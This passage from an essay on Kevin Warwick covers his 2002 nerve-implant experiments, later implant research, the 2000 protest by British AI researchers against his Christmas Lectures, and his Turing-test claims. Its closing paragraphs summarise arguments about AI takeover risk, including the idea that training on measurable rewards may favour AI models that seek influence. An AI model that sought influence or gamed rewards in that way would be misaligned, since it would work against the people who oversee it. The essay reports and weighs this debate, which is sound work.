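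He also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand. The chair's controller stepped through the possible movements, and a signal from the nerve stopped it at the one he wanted. A single push-button could have done the same job, but the nerve signal might help a person who can't press a button.

The ultrasonic test was the clearest attempt at enhancement, that is, at giving a healthy person a new ability. The team fitted ultrasonic distance sensors to the rim of a baseball cap and connected them to the array. Warwick felt no pulses when nothing was nearby. As an object approached, the pulses came faster in proportion, reaching their maximum rate at 30 cm. Once he could recognise pulses, he needed only five or six minutes to learn to use the cap. He walked blindfolded round a cluttered laboratory, more slowly than usual, and was frightened when someone moved an object quickly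 towards him.

That fright is good evidence that he had stopped working out what the pulses meant and was reacting to something close. In *Upgrading Humans via Implants* he went further and called the pulses a new form of sensory input, distinct from touch. That claim is harder to accept, because Warwick was the only witness to the feeling, and he described another set of pulses to Selim and Drinkell as a tingling "like a mild electric shock". The badge objection also applies here, since a buzzer on the forehead could have indicated distance by how fast it buzzed, and the experiment did not compare the implant with one. In *An attempt to extend human sensory capabilities by means of implant technology*, Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2005) said they aimed to feed signals to the brain without using an existing sense, so they needed that comparison to show what bypassing the skin had gained.

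On 10 June 2002, Boulos inserted fine electrodes into a nerve in Irena's arm for an afternoon. She and Warwick sat on opposite sides of the laboratory, with Warwick blindfolded. When she closed her hand, a computer detected the nerve signal and sent a message over the internet to a second computer, which radioed it to the equipment on his arm. He felt one pulse each time. The link also worked in the other direction.

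Warwick called this the first electronic communication between two human nervous systems, and it probably was. He could only count pulses; he didn't feel her hand close or learn anything about her mood. The pulses had meaning only because they both knew that one pulse stood for one movement, as a telegraph operator knows what a dot stands for. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) used the fairly accurate word "radiotelegraphy" in the subtitle of *Thought communication and control*. They presented the experiment as a first step towards thought communication, for which the implants would have to be in the brain or spinal cord.

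John Chapin, a neuroscientist who had steered rats using brain implants, told Selim and Drinkell that the further steps were "effectively impossible". He said movement is controlled by fairly specific parts of the brain, while abstract thought and emotion are spread all over it. Warwick replied that stimulating certain areas can already produce fear or anger, so recording and replaying such signals was not a big further step. But producing fear is much easier than conveying what someone is afraid of. Philip Kennedy, who had put electrodes into the brains of five patients, defended Warwick, saying the field was so new that any observation on a human was important.

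Surgeons removed the array on 18 June, after 96 days, because the connection through the skin was wearing out. Warwick had no infection, no noticeable loss of feeling or movement in the hand and, in later tests, no measurable lasting damage. This may have been the most useful result for medicine, though it came from one man over three months.

### Implants since 2002

Versions of the same array are now common in research on paralysis. The first person to have one in the brain for the long term received it in 2004. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, 2024) identified 67 people who, between 1998 and 2023, had received a brain implant for controlling a machine, communicating or restoring touch. Of these, 38 had an array of this type. All 67 had entered the trials because of an injury, a degenerative disease or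 a stroke. No regulator had yet approved such an implant for sale, and in some people the signal deteriorated within a year.

Implants have since become much more capable. In 2023 two research groups decoded the attempted speech of people with paralysis at 62 and 79 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, began human trials in January 2024 and had implanted twelve people with severe paralysis by September 2025.

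Work on nerves in the arm has continued too, mostly for amputees. *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans* (2017) described volunteers who each had a 100-electrode array in the median nerve and another in the ulnar nerve. The researchers could use 96 electrodes on each array, about four times as many as Warwick's team could. The volunteers moved a virtual hand and felt sensations in their missing hand. In February 2026, Wallace, Cubillos and colleagues reported in *Regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces (RPNIs) and implanted electrodes improve online control* that implanted electrodes and surgically rebuilt nerve endings gave better control of artificial hands and wrists.

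Enhancement has made almost no progress by comparison. Warwick told Abram in 2019 that he knew of no further experiments using the array for enhancement, which he found surprising. Speed may be the reason. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so, going by the speech figures, a healthy person who had brain surgery to talk to a computer would communicate more slowly than by talking.

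Healthy people have taken up simpler implants. Warwick estimated in 2019 that several thousand people had chips like the one from 1998, and nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam had used them to admit guests. *Human enhancement through the lens of experimental and speculative neurotechnologies* describes people with magnets under the skin and the artist Moon Ribas, who has implants connected to online seismographs. They let her feel earthquakes around the world, though a vibrating bracelet could do much the same.

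Kennedy probably came closest to taking Warwick's next step. In 2014 he had a surgeon in Belize put electrodes into his healthy brain. He wanted recordings of speech for research on paralysed patients, and for a time after the operation he couldn't speak. Warwick had hoped to have a brain implant by 2015. Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, warned in Scientific American that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor willing to do it without a medical reason. In 2019 Warwick told Abram that linking one brain to another was still to be done.

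## The protest by British AI researchers

Some of Warwick's colleagues thought his fame was undeserved well before the Royal Institution chose him. In February 2000 Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex, who wrote on the ethics of AI, compared him to the people who strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers long before there was a science of flight. *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001), an article on the technology news site The Register, repeated the remark. It also repeated the site's earlier report that some scientists wanted the British Association, which promotes science to the public, to drop Warwick from its list of spokespeople. The Register had mocked Warwick since 1999 and is a hostile source.

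### From the announcement to the letters

On 15 September, Times Higher Education's *The prophet speaks* (2000) announced that Warwick would give the Christmas Lectures. A month later Mark Bishop, a lecturer in Warwick's own department, was due to give a talk arguing that computers can't be conscious. The Register's *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts* (2000) exaggerated by presenting this as a revolt. Bishop could have been right without damaging Warwick's main argument, because a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to take control of a power station.

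In the week the lectures began, some scientists were calling Warwick a "buffoon" and others were shocked to see him follow Faraday, according to Times Higher Education's *In the news* (2000). Warwick was unfazed and suggested it was arrogant to argue that humans would always be more intelligent than machines.

Simon Colton, a computer scientist, wrote the protest for the committee of a British research body, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. It appeared in Times Higher Education on 21 December. Warwick had given the first lecture the week before, and Channel 4 was due to show it on 26 December. But the committee wrote of lectures that Warwick "is to present", so it was objecting to the choice of lecturer, not to anything he had said on stage.

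The committee's main complaint was that people often presented Warwick as an AI expert although his opinions were "in many respects far removed from the majority view in AI". A news story in the same paper quoted a harsher version, "so far removed", which left out "in many respects". The committee also called him "a masterful self-publicist on fashionable but debatable science". It thought the 1998 implant, which did nothing a badge couldn't do, had trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. It feared that a platform as prominent as the Christmas Lectures would give his views authority with children.

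The committee also objected to long-term prediction in general. It coined the word "computologers" for people who use computer science to foretell the future, much as astrologers use astronomy. It put Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist, in the same category because he held that computers will never be intelligent. The committee accused him of basing this view on ill-defined words such as "creativity" and "understanding". Colton wrote that the society refrained from long-term predictions and worked on automating tasks such as proving theorems, finding protein structures and beating chess grandmasters.

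Criticising Penrose as well was consistent, since he predicted the opposite of what Warwick did. The comparison with astrology is unfair to both men, however, because Penrose gave a mathematical argument that others could attack, as many did, and Warwick gave dates by which some of his forecasts have failed. Also, if a society won't discuss the long term, the public hears about it only from others.

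The Royal Institution had received 28 complaints by then. Alan Winter, its director of operations, told Times Higher Education that a number of them looked "remarkably similar", and that a certain sector in robotics "has it in for Kevin". He was hinting at an organised campaign. There may well have been one, but that would not make the objections any less sound. Members of the committee had also considered complaining to the advertising regulator that the Royal Institution was describing Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it.

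They were still considering a "robots won't rule" conference, which would itself have committed them to a long-term prediction. A contributor to the society's convention earlier that year had suggested the phrase as a slogan for a league of programmers. The conference probably never happened. The society, usually known as AISB, held its next convention in York in March 2001, and Colton chaired it. The call for participation lists seven symposia, including one on emotion and one on creativity, but none on robot rule. AISB's *Convention Proceedings* lists no symposium on the subject for 2002 either, though a small separate meeting could have left no trace.

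Warwick dismissed the protest, saying the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Winter called him a respected academic and a good communicator. Neither addressed the committee's worry, since a lecture can excite children and still give them a wrong idea of AI.

Ralph Rayner, who had attended every lecture, defended Warwick in *A Christmas cheer*, a letter in Times Higher Education dated 12 January 2001. He wrote that the lectures were not "sensationalist", a word he attributed to the society. The published article doesn't use that word, though it does use "hyperbole" and "stories of doom". Rayner hoped the Royal Institution would not let the society influence its choice of future lecturers. He also complained that academics always seem to criticise any scientist who reaches a wide audience. That was too sweeping, because the committee had praised some earlier Christmas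 lecturers as "truly visionary professors".

### Whether the lectures were sensational

Rayner's is the only surviving detailed opinion from someone who attended. The Register's *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (2001) accused Warwick of "sapping the life-force" out of the children who watched, but did not describe anything he said or did. Quernstone's blogger wrote in *Background* that they "pretty much gave up" on the Christmas Lectures when the Royal Institution invited Warwick, which is also an objection to the choice of lecturer.

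The publicity was mostly about helpful machines and tended to phrase the worry as a question. Windfall Films, for instance, asked "are we humans being left behind?" Warwick was often much blunter elsewhere. According to an undated Tech Monitor report, he told a British Association conference that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years and could decide to destroy the human race soon after. The committee therefore had good reason to expect lurid lectures. But nobody has produced evidence that the lectures the children heard were lurid, and according to Rayner they were not.

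### Publicity and overclaiming

The charge of self-publicity was better founded. In August 2000 newspapers reported Warwick's claim that watching television could raise a person's IQ. Times Higher Education described experiments in which watching *This Morning*, a daytime magazine programme, raised IQ more than last-minute revision did. The story was good publicity for his book *QI*, but fitted badly with his view in the book that no single number can capture intelligence.

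A weaker accusation came from The Register, which doubted that Warwick had written 300 papers because its own search had found fewer than 50. The search proved little, because engineers publish much of their work in conference proceedings, which the databases of 2001 covered badly.

Warwick thought that putting himself "out on a limb" probably made a few people jealous. In 2019 he told Abram that a group at Sussex used to complain about "Warwick and his publicity machine". He said the machine was his 16-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and had nothing to do. She photocopied some notes about the 1998 implant and sent them to newspapers. His account confirms that he sought coverage. *I, Cyborg*, his 2002 autobiography, "meticulously catalogues" his media appearances, according to *Short Cuts* in the London Review of Books, and acknowledges the criticism they brought him.

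A Christmas lecturer's job is partly to attract attention, so wanting it should not disqualify anyone. Warwick's pursuit of attention did more harm when frightened people took his claims seriously. After the murder of two girls in Soham in August 2002, the parents of an 11-year-old decided to have Warwick implant a chip in her so that they could trace her if she was abducted. The children's charity Barnardo's criticised the idea, and the plan was not carried out. Warwick's 1998 transponder had worked only near a coil in a doorway, so finding a missing child would have required a very different device.

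Critics accused Warwick of overclaiming again in 2014. That June, he and his colleague Huma Shah ran a set of Turing tests at the Royal Society in London. In each test, a judge chatted by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tried to tell which was which. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time and called it a milestone.

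The 30% pass mark came from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, where he used it to forecast how well machines would do by about 2000. He never said that reaching it would show that a machine could think. Critics also objected to the character, since a judge will forgive odd answers and bad grammar in a foreign child. Warwick defended the choice to Abram by saying that any human in the test is a particular character too, so a machine imitating a human has to be one. He's right that pretending is allowed, as the test is a game of imitation, but a character whose mistakes are easily excused makes the game easier.

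A later experiment suggests how low the mark was. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and judges took it for the human 23% of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 73% when the researchers told it to play a character and 36% when they didn't, so the critics were right that the character matters. By 2019 Warwick was claiming less than he had in 2014. He told Abram that Goostman had passed "just about", in a "nice test of conversation, but nothing more".

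### What AI researchers believed in 2000, and since

The committee wrote that "in our opinion" most AI researchers did not share such predictions, but it gave no figures and didn't mention asking the society's members. The best poll available was one that Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, had published in *Nature* in 1973. He had questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The poll was too old to establish what researchers thought in 2000, but it doesn't support the idea that only cranks had ever worried.

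Researchers who wrote about the subject around 2000 mostly disagreed with Warwick. *Just Another Artifact* argued that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI distracted from the real danger, misuse by the people who controlled it. Whitby and Oliver (2000) considered the question more carefully in a paper finished nine months before the lectures. They wrote that people should not hastily dismiss predictions of machine tyranny, and concluded that it was possible "but neither inevitable nor probable". They thought it would require humans to make a long series of clearly mistaken choices. They also worried that talk of a takeover might lead to legal limits on AI research. Whitby was the critic who brought up the tower jumpers, so someone could think Warwick a showman and still take his subject seriously. The committee would have done better to make this case than to compare him to an astrologer.

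Proper surveys of AI researchers came later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which is also the latest date in the forecast on the cover of *March of the Machines*.

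Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also took place in late 2023, before most of the recent progress. Even so, it supports the committee on one point: Warwick said machines would rule, and the typical researcher thought that unlikely. But it counts heavily against treating the question as unfit for scientists, because most engineers would not accept a 5% chance of disaster in a bridge.

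Some of the most respected people in the field are more worried than the median researcher. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google the same year to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has since warned that people may lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. The committee called Warwick remote from AI, but that description fits neither Christiano nor Hinton, though two researchers are not a representative sample.

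Others share Warwick's fear, but that doesn't show that he had good reasons for it. Whitby and Oliver pointed out that he cited only superior intelligence to explain why machines would tyrannise people, and they rejected his assertion that intelligence is enough to gain power. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano based his worry on how people train AI. Training rewards a model for scoring well on what people can measure, which isn't the same as helping them, and it may favour models that seek influence because influence helps them to score well. If that is the danger, engineers can look for it in existing models and try to change the rewards. Warwick gave them nothing to look for, because his argument led to the same conclusion however they trained their machines. The closest example to Christiano's point in Warwick's own work is Roger, the half-marathon robot that chased the sun,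 which Warwick described to teachers in September 2000 as the first robot with an athletic injury.
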